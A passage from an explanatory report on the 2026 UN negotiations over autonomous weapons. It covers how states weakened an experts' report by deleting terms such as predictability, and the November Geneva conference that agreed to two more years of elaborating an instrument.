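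Less than two days later, the experts adopted a report without the four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, which also lost its references to design, development and ethical considerations. The United States had also disputed the ban on using weapons with effects that commanders can't anticipate and limit, because it considered the ban unclear and a duplicate of existing rules. United Nations records show that on the last afternoon Türkiye still listed the paragraph containing this ban among those using the word "must", so the paragraph probably survived in some form.

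If Pakistan's reasoning is right, the properties that the deleted words describe are still needed. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. They can't do that if they can't predict how the weapon will behave. The deletions matter more for designers and testers than for commanders. A commander still has to foresee a weapon's effects, but her government is no longer explicitly asked in the text to give her a weapon whose effects she can foresee.

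### The November 2026 conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. On the first day, Russia held up the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

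Most parties wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed starting the negotiations. Austria's delegate had argued in September that another mandate just for discussions would not settle anything. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported before the conference that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a new protocol within a year. A campaigner quoted in Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026) said that Britain, Germany and France proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

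The United States argued that existing law already provides a framework for autonomous weapons, and proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how people control these weapons. The ICRC, however, argues that existing law doesn't sufficiently address their specific risks.

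Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

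The two years give the experts time to take up Russia's offer to define the disputed terms. They could start with predictability, calling a weapon predictable if a trained commander can forecast its effects well enough to judge the attack she is considering. Armies could test this without revealing how their software works, which would address one common reason for secrecy. This definition would not satisfy states that object to any new obligation, and they can still block the result under the consensus rule.
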